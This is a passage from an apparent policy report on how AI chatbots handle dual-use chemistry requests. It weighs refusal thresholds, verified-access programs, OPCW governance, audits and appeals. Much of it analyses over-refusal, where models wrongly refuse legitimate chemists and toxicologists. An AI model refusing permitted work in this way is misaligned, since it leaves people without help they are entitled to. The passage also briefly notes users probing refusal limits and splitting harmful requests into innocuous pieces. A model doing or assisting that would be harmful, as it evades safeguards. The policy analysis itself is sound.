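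Holding a request is tolerable only if someone can review it. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who deploys the system must still decide how to resolve held requests. A laboratory could have its safety officer review them, but a chatbot with millions of users has no such person, so for most users a hold would amount to a refusal.

The test requests were also easier to interpret than real ones would be. The researchers filled in templates instead of collecting real questions, and they had examined the wording during development, although none of it exactly matched the training text. Real users misspell names, ask about several things at once and leave out what they want. The researchers did try templates that mixed several actions, and again the system allowed no operational request about a risk compound, but there were only 12 of these templates. They also did not connect the system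 to live laboratory tools.

The range of chemistry was also narrow, with medicines and psychoactive drugs making up 88.5% of the 3,344 compounds in the underlying collection. Only 31, less than 1%, have the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules as their main source. The results are therefore reasonably good evidence about relatives of known drugs but very weak evidence about chemical weapons.

### A million requests

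When harmful requests are rare, most of the people a rule flags are honest, as with suspicious orders. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 of a million chemistry requests are harmful, and that a rule catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It stops 19 harmful requests and refuses about 10,000 legitimate ones.

One way to get the error rate as low as 1% is to refuse a request only if it both concerns a flagged substance and asks for help making or acquiring something. Suppose that 5% of legitimate requests meet the first condition and 20% meet the second. If the two are unrelated, only 5% × 20% = 1% meet both. Out of a million legitimate requests, this combined test would refuse 10,000, while a rule that considered only the substance would refuse 50,000 and one that considered only the action would refuse 200,000.

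Refusing only when both the substance and the requested action are flagged lets more harmful requests through. If each check catches 97.5% of harmful requests and the two checks' errors are unrelated, both will flag only about 95%. Wrong refusals would probably fall by less in practice, because chemists who ask about flagged substances are more likely than other people to need to buy them.

In this example, the developer would gain little by making the rule more sensitive, because a rule that caught every harmful request would stop only one more. Lowering the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would spare about 9,000 people from being wrongly flagged.

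Published tests of moderation systems show the same effect. *SITO* (2026) examined a commercial service that screens text for harm, which wrongly flagged only 1.3% of difficult but harmless English cases. It made these mistakes in three categories, including bullying. If 1% of all messages were harmful, only 18% to 36% of its flags in those categories would be correct. Harmful requests in the invented chemistry example are 500 times rarer than the 1% assumed here.

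### When a refusal is worth its cost

Whether 10,000 wrong refusals are too high a price for stopping 19 harmful requests depends on what is at stake in each. Let B be the benefit lost by refusing a legitimate request, L the expected harm averted by refusing a harmful one, and p the chance that a request is harmful. By the same reasoning as for passing a request to a weaker model, a refusal is worthwhile if

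p × L > (1 − p) × B

which rearranges to

p > B ÷ (B + L)

If L is 1,000 times B, the threshold is 1 ÷ 1,001, or about 0.1%. If L is 10 times B, the threshold is 1 ÷ 11, or about 9%.

Doctors have used the same reasoning for decades to decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. Under the rule in *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018), a doctor treats when the probability of disease exceeds 1 ÷ (1 + B/H), where B is the benefit of treating someone who is ill and H is the harm of treating someone who is not. Refusing a request corresponds to treating the patient, so B corresponds to L here and H to the lost benefit. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives two examples. Doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but they want to be nearly certain of cancer before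 they start chemotherapy.

In the example of a million requests, 19 of about 10,019 flagged requests are harmful, so p is about 0.19%. Refusing the flagged requests is worthwhile only if L is more than about 526 times B, so it is worthwhile at 1,000 times but not at 10 times. Refusing the unflagged requests too would stop one more harmful request but also block about 990,000 legitimate ones, so it would be worthwhile only if L were more than about 990,000 times B.

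L depends on both the damage a poisoning would do and how likely a refusal is to prevent it. Suppose the damage is 10,000 times B. If one refusal in ten prevents it, L is 1,000 times B and the threshold is 0.1%. If only one in a thousand does, because nearly everyone finds the answer elsewhere, L is 10 times B and the threshold is 9%. People who agree about how terrible an attack would be may therefore still disagree about refusals, only because they differ on whether a refusal would stop it.

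The formula also helps explain why the combined test treats the four kinds of request differently. For a protective request, L is usually small and B can be very large, because a worker who gets no answer about a leaking drum may be injured. If B is greater than L, the threshold is above 50%, and the model should answer unless the user is probably malicious. For help acquiring a highly toxic chemical, L may be thousands of times B, so the threshold is very low. The cybersecurity framework covers much the same quantities. Its attack-related ratings help estimate L, its defensive benefit is part of B, and a request that legitimate users seldom make may have a higher p.

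### What the formula leaves out

Nobody knows the true values of the formula's inputs. A developer can count flagged requests but rarely learns what users did afterward, so its estimate of p is partly a guess. L is even harder to estimate because it concerns attacks that mostly have not happened. At thresholds near 0.1%, an error in either figure can reverse the decision. The formula is therefore more useful for showing which assumption a policy depends on than for calculating the policy.

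It also offers only two choices, answering and refusing. A chatbot can instead give a general answer that leaves out the operational part, as the models that Yuan and colleagues trained do. Suppose L is 10 times B, and a general answer keeps 60% of the benefit and prevents 90% of the harm. Compared with a full answer, honest users lose 0.4B of benefit and 9B of harm is prevented, so the general answer is better when p is above 0.4 ÷ 9.4, or about 4%. If the chatbot refuses, honest users lose another 0.6B and only 1B more harm is prevented, so refusing is better than the general answer only when p is above 0.6 ÷ 1.6, or about 38%. The general answer is therefore best when p is between about 4% and 38%.

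Models do not yet choose reliably among these options. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) compared models' answers to requests that shared a task but differed in intent. It found that models could look safe on average while handling versions of the same task inconsistently, and that some of their more abstract answers were still unsafe.

Another choice is to find out more. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) derived two thresholds for doctors who can order a diagnostic test. Doctors do nothing below the lower threshold, treat above the upper one, and order the test in between. The review category in ChemGuard-MS has a similar role. The thresholds depend on how reliable and how costly the test is. For a chatbot, asking the user a question is easy but unreliable, and evidence of who the user is could be a better test.

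The formula adds up harms and benefits without regard to who receives them. A patient who accepts a risky treatment also stands to gain from it, but an honest chemist who is refused an answer is made worse off to protect strangers. Djulbegovic and colleagues let patients give the harms of treatment more or less weight than the harms of the disease, but a developer has no single person whose preferences could set these weights. The developer may also want to give extra weight to a catastrophe, since an average counts one attack that kills 1,000 people the same as 1,000 separate fatal poisonings.

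Wrong refusals are also spread unevenly. If a model wrongly refuses 10,000 of a million requests, the average inconvenience may be small, but the same toxicologists may receive hundreds of those refusals. Someone whose model refuses every tenth question may stop using it for work altogether, and then they also lose its help with the other nine.

Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against double counting. Their rule assumes that the probability of disease and the value of the outcomes are independent, so it gives the wrong threshold when the same event helps to define both. A developer could make a similar mistake by lowering L because most users are honest, which p already accounts for.

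Finally, p can change in response to the rule. If honest chemists stop using a chatbot that keeps refusing them, a larger share of the remaining operational requests will be harmful, and the formula will seem to justify the refusals that drove the chemists away. People who mean harm can also adapt, as drug traffickers did when governments listed their precursors. The requests a rule flags may then become less dangerous while the harmful ones move elsewhere.

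## Giving verified users more access

When a chatbot can't tell from a request whether the user is an honest chemist or someone planning a poisoning, the developer can look for evidence about the user. Under verified access, the developer checks users' identity and legitimate need, then lets the chatbot answer more of their questions. Making up a story in a chat window is far easier than faking an employer's confirmation or a safety certificate. Governments rely on similar evidence when they license companies to trade in drug precursors.

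A request alone may not be enough to distinguish a legitimate researcher from someone planning harm. In explaining its biology safeguards, Anthropic points out that scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. If they had asked a chatbot about this work, their questions might have looked much like a poisoner's, but their employer could have confirmed what they were working on.

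### How a check changes the odds

A check is useful if honest users pass it much more often than harmful ones. It changes the odds that a request is harmful as follows:

odds after passing = odds before × (share of harmful users who pass ÷ share of honest users who pass)

In the earlier example of a million requests, 19 of about 10,019 flagged requests were harmful, or 0.19%. Suppose 80% of the honest users and 5% of the harmful ones would pass a check. That leaves about 8,000 honest requests and one harmful one, so the harmful share among verified users falls to about 0.012%. Among everyone else it rises to about 0.9%. If refusing a harmful request prevents 1,000 times as much harm as refusing an honest one causes, refusal is worthwhile when the harmful share is above about 0.1%. The developer should then answer the verified users and refuse the others, even though their requests are the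 same.

The result depends heavily on how many harmful users pass verification. If 40% of them do, the harmful share among verified users is about 0.095%, just below the 0.1% threshold. Verified users are also more likely to have a laboratory and could do more damage with the answer. If that doubles the harm a refusal prevents, the threshold drops to 0.05% and the developer should refuse verified users too.

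### The access-control proposal

Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, proposes building a whole safeguard around such checks. It concerns "grey-zone" requests, whose harmfulness depends on who is asking and why. The model would refuse these by default, but users could unlock particular categories of knowledge by verifying themselves. The system has four parts:

1. **Content categories.** Specialists divide a field into topics and rate the risk of each. They would have to go below the level of a whole organism or compound, because buying, preparing and purifying something involve different knowledge.
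2. **Verification.** Each category has its own requirement. In the paper's biology example, basic knowledge is open to everyone, gene-editing protocols require proof of identity, and some knowledge about viruses requires a biosafety certificate.
3. **Classification.** While the model writes, the system works out which category the answer belongs to and whether the user has access to it.
4. **Response.** If the user lacks access, the system can refuse and explain which verification is missing. When it is unsure of the category, it can let the model write the answer but log the exchange and review the answer before the user sees it.

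Wybitul cites the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules, which list precursors as well as finished agents, as evidence that specialists can divide a field this way. This is weak support because the schedules classify chemicals, and a list of precursors does not show which facts about them are dangerous.

Classification is the hardest part technically. A developer could train a separate model for each level of access, so that the public one lacks the restricted knowledge, but it might have to maintain dozens of models. It could also use classifiers like those companies already run, but these are sometimes less capable than the model they monitor, so they can miss things. Wybitul proposes storing each category of knowledge in a separate module inside one model. The system would check the user's access whenever a module became active. Someone who kept the module from activating would avoid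 the check but also lose the knowledge. Nobody had tested this design when the paper appeared, and Wybitul calls it entirely theoretical.

The proposal addresses over-refusal by letting users verify themselves to get help the model would otherwise refuse. If a developer asks for verification only where it would have refused anyway, an honest user can either accept the refusal or complete the check. Wybitul calls this a strict improvement, but it is one only if the developer doesn't start refusing more requests. A developer may do so because refusing unverified users seems less harmful once honest users can verify themselves.

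Harmful answers are harder to prevent, because a person can split a harmful project into questions that each look ordinary. To prevent this, the developer has to require verification for some answers that anyone can get today, which inconveniences honest users even if the system makes no mistakes. Wybitul estimates that a deliberately crude rule, requiring verification for every question about pathogens, would affect only 0.85% of all queries, compared with about 0.5% that an existing classifier system wrongly refused.

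That average combines most users, who would never notice the rule, with virologists, who might encounter it every day. An equally crude rule for chemistry would probably affect a larger share of queries, because even people who have never worked in a laboratory ask about medicines and cleaning products.

Wybitul acknowledges other limits. Some dangerous knowledge may consist entirely of pieces that legitimate work also needs, so no category could restrict one without restricting the other. Some certificates may be too hard to get, and classifiers will sometimes require verification for harmless answers.

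### Programs at Anthropic and OpenAI

Both companies ran verified-access programs in 2026, but for the life sciences. Chemistry comes in mainly as part of drug discovery.

Anthropic took several months to open its program. When it released Fable 5 in June, it planned to let selected biology researchers use the model without its biology and chemistry safeguards but with its cybersecurity safeguards, according to AiNews' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5 With Trust-Based AI Access*. In August, Fable 5 was still passing professional biology questions to a weaker model. According to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, biology and chemistry researchers would be limited to its Opus models for now, and the company was working with the US government on access to the stronger Mythos models. Anthropic had just enrolled the first participants.

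The Life Sciences Verification Program has since opened to applications. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the model as available to vetted life scientists and to organizations that defend against cyberattacks. Members of the life sciences program get more permissive biology safeguards. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model with stronger safeguards, so approval changes what a user may do with the model but not the underlying model itself.

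One of OpenAI's routes to greater access is *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, an application form for organizations that want to use the company's main models for biology. Applicants must prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and describe a research purpose that fits their institution's mission. Approved uses include drug and vaccine development, public health, safety work, regulatory compliance and supervised teaching.

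According to OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, the company's models may give approved institutions more detailed answers in dual-use areas, but they still block material associated with weaponization or other acute risks. This limit is important because a researcher's credentials justify access to research, and no legitimate job in drug discovery requires a usable weapon.

GPT-Rosalind, a specialized model, covers chemistry more directly. Its tests included reasoning about chemical reaction mechanisms, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). When OpenAI released it in April, only qualified business customers in the United States could use it. In June, the company improved the model's medicinal chemistry and offered a preview to eligible organizations worldwide, according to Tarre's *OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind for life sciences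 research* (2026). The preview ended in September, when the model became generally available to eligible organizations.

| Program | Who can qualify | What approval opens | What limits remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Life Sciences Verification Program | Vetted life science professionals and organizations | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards | Some safeguards; by default, Anthropic keeps Mythos data for 30 days |
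| OpenAI: Trusted Access for Biology Research | Vetted organizations | Main models for approved biology work | Only the uses in the approved application |
| OpenAI: Life Science Research Special Access Program | Selected institutions with service agreements | More detail in dual-use areas | No help with weaponization or other acute risks |
| OpenAI: GPT-Rosalind | Eligible organizations | A specialized model for biology, chemistry and drug discovery | Only approved users, in secure settings |

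None of these programs is designed for the business in the opening example that wants to buy an industrial chemical. A paint manufacturer or a water company does no life science research, so it would probably have to make do with the answers the model gives everyone. Those may be enough for a purchasing question, since the supplier will check the buyer anyway. They are more likely to be inadequate for an industrial chemist with a technical question about a toxic intermediate.

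### What precursor licenses add

The EU has far more experience with checking users. About 4,000 companies held an active license or registration for drug precursors in 2023. The European Commission estimates that 92% of them are small or medium-sized. No public source gives the share for precursor companies, so the Commission used the figure for the most closely related branches of chemical manufacturing. If the estimate is roughly right, small firms can get through a licensing system.

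About 3,500 companies also have to check their customers' paper declarations of intended use. Authorities consider these declarations error-prone, and the Commission says the companies lack adequate safeguards to ensure the declarations are correct. In the Commission's public consultation, 27 of 53 respondents found them very or moderately burdensome.

The declarations cost companies far more than licenses and registrations do. Companies spend about €0.22 million a year in total on renewing licenses and registrations, plus €0.74 million in one-time costs for new ones. The declarations cost them €22.5 million a year, or about €6,400 for each company that checks them. These figures cover only paperwork, not the secure storage that some licenses require, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that checking a user once is much cheaper than asking for a purpose at every transaction.

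A chatbot that asks "what is this for?" before each answer is collecting customer declarations. Asking is easy, but users can falsify their answers at least as easily as they could a paper form. A developer would do better to verify a user once and then check whether later requests fit the approved purpose. OpenAI's application form allows for this, because the customer describes its work in advance and may use the program only for that work.

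Verification can also be slow. The Commission reports that businesses can wait up to three months, which makes it harder for them to respond to changes in the market. A researcher who waited that long for access to an AI model might be approved for one that the company had already replaced. Developers can be quicker, though. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* gives a target of seven business days for decisions on its separate cybersecurity program.

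A developer could also require only a light identity check before giving moderately sensitive answers, modeled on the simple notification that the Commission has proposed for small research quantities. Wybitul estimates that commercial identity services have a one-time cost of less than $2 per user. Such a check doesn't show what work a person does, but it leaves a record that investigators can use after an attack, and it may deter someone who doesn't want their name attached to the question.

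### Privacy

Verification links a person's real name to what they ask. Wybitul warns of surveillance and leaks, and recommends clear privacy policies and monitoring tools that summarize use without exposing individuals. Companies also have secrets to protect, because a drug company's questions may reveal which molecule it is working on long before it applies for a patent.

Anthropic is developing a partial alternative to storing customers' data for 30 days. Automated monitoring would run on prompts and answers stored on the customer's own infrastructure, so Anthropic would not have to retain them. This would protect a large company's secrets fairly well, but it would do less for an employee, whose employer would hold the records.

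Developers can limit the problem by verifying only the users who want restricted answers. A warehouse worker who asks how to dispose of a chemical drum, or a parent whose child has swallowed something, should not have to prove their identity first.

### Students, small firms and poorer countries

Verifying users through institutions favors people who belong to one. OpenAI accepts supervised scientific education as an approved use, so a university could apply on behalf of its students. A student whose university has not applied, or who is studying alone, has no obvious way to get access. Anthropic's cybersecurity program does accept independent researchers, though only at one level of access, which suggests that a developer can assess individuals if it is willing to give them less access.

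A developer can also let one trusted person vouch for others. For its discounted subscription for scientists, which does not unlock any restricted answers, Anthropic checks only that the head of a laboratory works at an academic or nonprofit institution. That person can then add the other researchers. The plan opened with 10,000 seats, more than twice the number of companies with EU precursor licenses, so delegation evidently makes it practical to admit many people, although the developer knows less about each of them.

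For small firms, the burden comes from the security requirements rather than the application. OpenAI's terms list channels for reporting misconduct, periodic reviews of who has access, background checks where appropriate, and a named person responsible for insider threats. The customer must also generally cover OpenAI's liabilities to others if someone uses the customer's access in breach of the terms. A pharmaceutical company already has staff for this work, but a company with four chemists would have to assign it to one of them and might not be able to afford the liability.

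In an earlier evaluation of the EU's precursor rules, small firms viewed them more favorably than large firms did, but in the latest consultation 28 of 46 respondents thought the burden was heavier for small firms. Some AI companies help users pay for access. The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model* reports that OpenAI covers the costs for selected developers working on pandemic preparedness. This removes a financial barrier for a few approved users but doesn't help those who cannot get approval.

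A researcher's access can depend more on their country than on their credentials. After US export controls interrupted access to Mythos 5 in the summer of 2026, Anthropic restored it for a set of American organizations. ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules* reports that Fable 5, which has stronger safeguards, returned worldwide on July 1, while Mythos 5 remained limited to approved US organizations and trusted partners.

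To address unequal access, Wybitul proposes that developers work with regional authorities and approve some users by hand where local certificates do not exist. This would help a well-known professor in a poor country but is less likely to help her students, because manual approval takes staff time and tends to favor people reviewers can easily look up.

### Insiders and stolen accounts

A credential proves who someone is and where they work, but not what they intend. Anthropic has blocked scientists over possible biological weapons work, and Gounder (2026) counts five such cases in *Anthropic report*, a physician's commentary on the company's findings. Some scientists like these would presumably pass an identity check.

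Developers can reply that verification is only one layer. OpenAI requires its customers to report misuse or suspected unauthorized access within 24 hours, much as precursor sellers must report suspicious orders. OpenAI can also suspend access whenever it considers this necessary. Verified scientists may also be easier to deter than anonymous users, because the logs identify them and they could lose their careers.

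These measures assume that the institution is honest. Anthropic cites a 2026 US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive chemical or biological weapons programs. A laboratory in such a program can supply genuine identity documents, a respectable research purpose and a security officer, and it will not report itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention has the same difficulty with governments that hide their stocks, even though its inspectors can visit sites. The developer's best protection is probably to refuse everyone help with weaponization, as OpenAI does, so that a laboratory that passes verification by deception gets help only with research.

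Someone who steals a verified account gets its access without passing the check. Drug traffickers already use the names and addresses of fake companies to move designer precursors. A stolen precursor license is of limited use, because the thief still needs someone to ship the goods and somewhere to receive them. A thief with a stolen password needs only one session to get an answer, and he keeps that answer after the company closes the account.

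A 24-hour reporting rule may therefore come too late, particularly if nobody notices the theft. Developers can reduce the damage by restricting access to approved devices and networks, and by looking more closely at accounts whose questions suddenly change. For example, if a toxicology laboratory's account has asked about liver damage for months and then asks about buying a nerve agent, the developer has good reason to pause it.

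### Models nobody can gate

No provider can verify the users of an open-weight model once they have downloaded it. A poisoner who fails a provider's check can use an open-weight model instead, and so can an honest chemist who finds applying for access too slow. The chemist's questions then leave no record with any developer, so verification that is too strict can reduce some of the oversight it was meant to provide.

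Verification still makes a difference where the gated model is substantially better than the open ones. Wybitul argues that developers will have more reason to use access controls as models improve, because specialized knowledge becomes more valuable to professionals and more dangerous in the wrong hands. That is plausible for the most advanced models, but open models improve too. Next year, a free model may be able to answer every question in a category that warrants a biosafety certificate today, and the developer should then stop requiring one.

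The open-weight objection is weaker when verification is meant to reduce over-refusal. Even if every poisoner had a capable open model, a medicinal chemist whom the best commercial model refuses would still benefit if verification got them its help.

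## Who sets the boundary and how much of it is published

Governments adopt lists of controlled chemicals in formal meetings, and anyone can look up what they decided. When the OPCW's members voted in 2021 on police use of certain chemicals that act on the nervous system, for example, Russia published its objections beforehand. An AI company's staff write its refusal rules and choose how much of them to publish. They can change the rules in an afternoon, without a vote by anyone outside the company.

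A public vote does not guarantee a fair decision. Russia voted on a practice its own forces had used in the Moscow theater. But other governments could read Russia's objections and answer them before voting, whereas when Anthropic reworded its higher weapons threshold, critics like Zvi could comment only afterward.

### Private arms control

Sofi, a policy researcher at Virginia Tech, argues in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes, But AI Companies Are Not Answering* (2026) that AI companies are building their own arms control system with no accountability to anyone else. Sofi begins with Anthropic's advertisement for a policy manager for chemical weapons and high-yield explosives. The manager will design tests of what Claude can do in these fields, plan safeguards against misuse, and respond quickly when worrying requests increase. Applicants need at least five years' experience in chemical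 weapons or explosives defense. OpenAI reportedly advertised a very similar job.

Sofi compares these employees to international inspectors. Inspectors work under a treaty and answer to governments, while the employees answer to a chief executive and a board. The employees have no formal duty to share their findings with the OPCW, and the company can overrule or dismiss them.

Sofi expects competition to weaken the rules companies set for themselves. His main evidence is version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026. Earlier versions promised that the company would pause development if it could not show adequate safeguards before a model crossed a danger threshold. Version 3.0 replaced that promise with explicitly non-binding public goals. Anthropic explained that a company that stops alone falls behind its competitors without making the world safer. Sofi quotes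 the Centre for the Governance of AI, which replied that by this logic Anthropic should push for stronger regulation.

This is good evidence that a company can drop an expensive promise, but weaker evidence about refusals, which cost a developer much less than a pause. Four months after the change, Anthropic released Fable 5 with very broad biology and chemistry safeguards. Competition had evidently not led the company to remove those safeguards, although it may have contributed to the later decision to narrow them.

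Sofi also complains that companies publish tests of whether their models could help cause a pandemic but typically give no such detail about chemical attacks. Anthropic's later system card for Mythos 5.1 only partly addresses this complaint, because its chemistry ratings are few and conflicting.

The arguments for letting developers set the rules are speed and expertise. Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* that AI companies usually learn of serious risks long before governments can respond. Anthropic narrowed its biology classifier within weeks, while the UN's 2024 listing took effect more than eight months after the vote. Outside bodies also lack staff who understand the models. The OPCW's advisers have told it to hire data scientists and software engineers.

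Speed helps only if the company uses it well, since a company can loosen a rule as quickly as it can tighten one. Companies also have only part of the expertise they need. Herzog and colleagues point out that developers may be the first to notice a new ability, but weapons specialists are needed to judge when it creates a real danger. They add that the industry has often stopped short of restricting its own valuable models. They propose a standing forum in which developers and outside experts would decide together which abilities need closer scrutiny or limits. The proposal came out of an April 2026 meeting in California, where more than 100 experts discussed nuclear and biological weapons. A forum built on that meeting could easily neglect chemistry, as the companies' own tests do.

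### The OPCW's report on AI

The OPCW's director-general set up a working group on AI in December 2024. Its 15 members came from 14 countries and included academics and people from the technology and chemical industries. They worked through 2025, met in The Hague and Shanghai, and heard 26 presentations. Their report, OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), appeared in March with 16 recommendations, many of them about how the OPCW could use AI in its own inspections, training and paperwork.

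The group found that the known chemical weapons have thousands of possible relatives, some of which may be just as lethal but fall outside current controls. AI could reduce the time and expertise a person needs to find them. It could also help the OPCW find them first, and the group recommends that the OPCW use AI to look for gaps in the schedules.

One known gap in the schedules is the toxin that five European governments say killed Navalny. The OPCW's director-general describes it as more toxic than VX, a nerve agent in Schedule 1. Killing someone with either is equally illegal, but member states do not have to declare an unscheduled toxin, so inspectors are less likely to learn of it before it is used.

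The group recommends that the OPCW keep an up-to-date list of companies that offer AI tools for planning chemical synthesis, with special attention to tools that anyone can use without verification. The OPCW would then tell these companies about the risks and encourage them to adopt safeguards. It would also work with AI researchers, chemists, publishers and journals. It has done similar work before, when it helped chemists draw up ethical guidelines. The group cites research that found such codes work best when scientists and security specialists keep talking to one another.

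The group also recommends a list of signs of AI misuse, which specialists from member states could draw up in workshops. The signs it suggests include interest in scheduled or highly toxic chemicals without a legitimate context, unusual query patterns, and anonymous access for sensitive work. These resemble the red flags that exporters look for under a catch-all clause. But the list is meant for national authorities, who don't normally see what people type into a chemistry tool. The companies that run the tools do, so the list would be of little use unless the companies also received it or reported what they saw.

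For those companies, which the group calls vendors, the report identifies three possible measures:

- checking users' identity and, where appropriate, their affiliation and purpose before giving them advanced capabilities
- screening for attempts to design prohibited or especially hazardous chemicals
- testing models for dangerous abilities before release

The group took these measures mainly from research on biological AI tools and laboratory services. It says only that similar measures may be relevant to chemistry, and offers no evidence of how well they would work there. It was also thinking more about specialized chemistry tools than general chatbots, and the largest chatbot developers already use some version of all three measures.

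The working group addressed its recommendations to the OPCW and its member states. As Sofi points out, the OPCW cannot make a private company submit its model tests for review, reveal what its red teams found, or consult anyone before a release.

The report does not bind the OPCW itself either. In their presentation *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*, Hotchkiss, the scientific board's secretary, and Mousannif, the group's vice-chair, describe the analysis as purely scientific and leave political decisions to the director-general and member states. On March 10, the OPCW's director-general told members that the report still needed the scientific board's formal adoption and his own endorsement. Governments reacted cautiously. In *Emerging Technologies* (2026), a statement to the same meeting, India took note of the recommendations and asked for consultations among states on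 how to implement them. Attas (2026), speaking for the European Union in *Emerging technologies*, welcomed the work and asked for outside experts and civil society to have a part in it.

Member states could supply the missing power by passing laws that bind companies. For Anthropic and OpenAI, those laws would mostly come from the United States.

### Watch lists for trusted firms

Whoever sets a boundary also has to decide who may read it. National authorities share the EU's voluntary monitoring list of non-scheduled drug precursors only with companies they trust. This keeps the list from traffickers, but European Commission staff acknowledge that it also keeps the list from some honest companies that deal in non-scheduled chemicals.

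Those companies might well need it. In the Commission's public consultation, 38 of 53 respondents called identifying substances a major or moderate problem. Twelve of 15 public authorities called it a major problem, compared with 9 of 29 companies. Companies may worry less because they rarely handle such chemicals, or because they don't notice when they do.

The EU publishes the name of every chemical it formally controls, since companies cannot obey a rule they cannot read. The monitoring list creates no legal duties, so authorities can keep it confidential without punishing anyone for not knowing what is on it. However, they miss warnings because the list is confidential.

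A simple model shows when secrecy is worth that price. Let s be the share of sellers who have the list, and let w be the share of traffickers who would read a published list and switch to a chemical that isn't on it. If traffickers choose sellers at random, and every seller with the list reports suspicious orders, a secret list exposes a share s of their orders and a published one exposes 1 − w. Publishing is therefore better if

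1 − w > s

If only 10% of sellers have the list, publishing it is better unless more than 90% of traffickers would switch chemicals in response; if 80% of sellers have it, that threshold falls to 20%. Traffickers in the EU have switched quickly in the past, so most would probably do so again. That favors secrecy, but only if authorities share the list with enough sellers. The easiest improvement may be to trust more companies with it.

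The EU's secrecy extends beyond the list. The Commission evaluated its precursor rules in 2020 and withheld an accompanying document for security reasons. Its public case for new rules cites that document several times, so outsiders cannot check some of the evidence.

The OPCW has been more open with its advice on screening customers. Indian Chemical News' *OPCW launches KYC guidelines to prevent diversion of chemicals for illicit use* (2026) reports that the organization launched "know your customer" guidelines at its members' annual conference. They aim to help the chemical industry detect suspicious transactions involving chemicals that people could use to make weapons, illicit drugs or explosives. A trafficker who reads this general advice learns that sellers may ask who he is, which he probably expected. He would learn much more from the names of unlisted chemicals. The guidelines are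 too new for anyone to know whether small sellers will use them.

### Publishing refusal rules

AI developers face the same trade-off when they publish their refusal rules. An honest chemist who can read the rules knows which questions the model will answer, whether to apply for verified access and when a refusal is a mistake. Outsiders can also see whether the company has quietly changed the rules. But a poisoner who reads them may also learn how to make a request look acceptable.

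Secrecy probably protects a chatbot less than it protects a watch list. A trafficker has to risk a shipment to find out which chemicals customs officers look for, while someone who wants to know what a chatbot refuses can ask it and risk only an account. The developer can make this harder by closing accounts that keep testing the limits, but it cannot hide a boundary that millions of people encounter every day.

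Different parts of a rule also carry different risks, as these invented examples show:

| Part of the rule | Example | Honest people who need it | What a poisoner gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principle | The model explains hazards but does not help people get around chemical controls | All users | Almost nothing |
| Conditions for access | Detailed toxicology questions require verification | Professionals | A reason to fake credentials |
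| Unlisted chemicals of concern | A list of names | Very few users | A list of chemicals that experts fear |
| Test questions and classifier settings | Requests that the classifier narrowly catches | Outside auditors | A guide to the weakest points |

A developer can therefore publish the principles and the conditions for access while keeping the names and test questions confidential. Large developers already do something similar. They publish their usage policies and model specifications, but generally not the detailed rules they use to train their classifiers. The public part can still be too vague to be useful. An industrial chemist cannot tell from Anthropic's ban on developing chemical weapons "or their precursors" which questions the model will answer. The company could add worked examples about common chemicals, including some requests that the model should answer, without naming anything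 obscure.

One drawback of publishing examples is that people will copy them. A rule that depends on the action requested should be harder to exploit this way than one that depends on the user's story. For example, a poisoner who learns that the model answers disposal questions can ask one, but the answer will only explain disposal.

### Outside audits

Someone outside the company can still inspect any part of a rule that has to stay secret. Sofi proposes that the law require every developer to submit its tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks to an outside body with the expertise to judge them. Companies would also have permanent channels to institutions such as the OPCW. This would address his complaint about accountability without publishing the tests.

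An auditor could check over-refusal fairly easily. Suppose it draws 1,000 chemistry refusals at random from a company's records, and its chemists judge that the model should have answered 400 of them. The estimated share of wrong refusals is then 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 37% to 43%. A sample of 1,000 is enough even for a service with millions of users.

Random sampling would not work for finding dangerous answers. If 20 in a million requests are harmful, a sample of 1,000 would contain 0.02 harmful requests on average, so the auditor would almost certainly find none. The auditor would have to write harmful requests and test the model's responses, which takes weapons expertise and creates a sensitive collection of test material. An audit that used only the company's records could therefore measure over-refusal precisely but provide almost no information about safety.

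Privacy is another difficulty, because a sample of real refusals contains users' questions. The AI company could remove identifying details first, though a drug company's questions might still reveal its research. Auditors also need to be independent, because an AI company that chooses and pays its auditor, and decides what the auditor sees, can find ways to get a favorable result.

### Appeals by wrongly refused users

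An audit can show that a rule blocks too many toxicologists, but it doesn't answer their questions. To answer them, a developer would need an appeals process, in which a person or a stronger model reviews a refusal at the user's request.

Reviewing appeals might be manageable. In the earlier hypothetical case, a model wrongly refused 10,000 chemistry questions a day. If users appealed 2% of those refusals and each review took six minutes, the 200 cases would take 20 hours a day, enough work for about three people. Appeals against correct refusals and automated complaints would add to this.

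Users can appeal only if they know that the model has held something back. Anthropic shows a notice when a weaker model takes over, but a general answer that leaves out the operational part may give no sign of the omission, and the user may think the answer is complete. Professionals are also more likely than parents or students to recognize a mistake, so a developer that learned only from appeals would mostly fix mistakes that affect experts.

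Reviewers would sometimes reverse a correct refusal, and a determined poisoner could appeal repeatedly to learn what persuades them. The developer can limit these risks by using appeals mainly to correct the general rule. If 50 people complain that the model won't explain a common hazard label, the developer can retrain the classifier. If one user appeals a refusal to say where to buy a highly toxic chemical, the developer should require verification instead, because the reviewer has no better evidence of the user's purpose than the model had.

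### Legal duties in late 2026

No law in force in the European Union or the United States tells AI developers which chemistry questions to refuse, but some laws require the largest developers to manage the risk that their models will help people make chemical weapons. In April 2026, Sofi cited the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found that most risk management at the leading companies was still voluntary. He said California's SB 53 and parts of the EU's AI Act require the largest developers to publish their risk frameworks. New York's RAISE Act will add similar duties when it takes effect in 2027.

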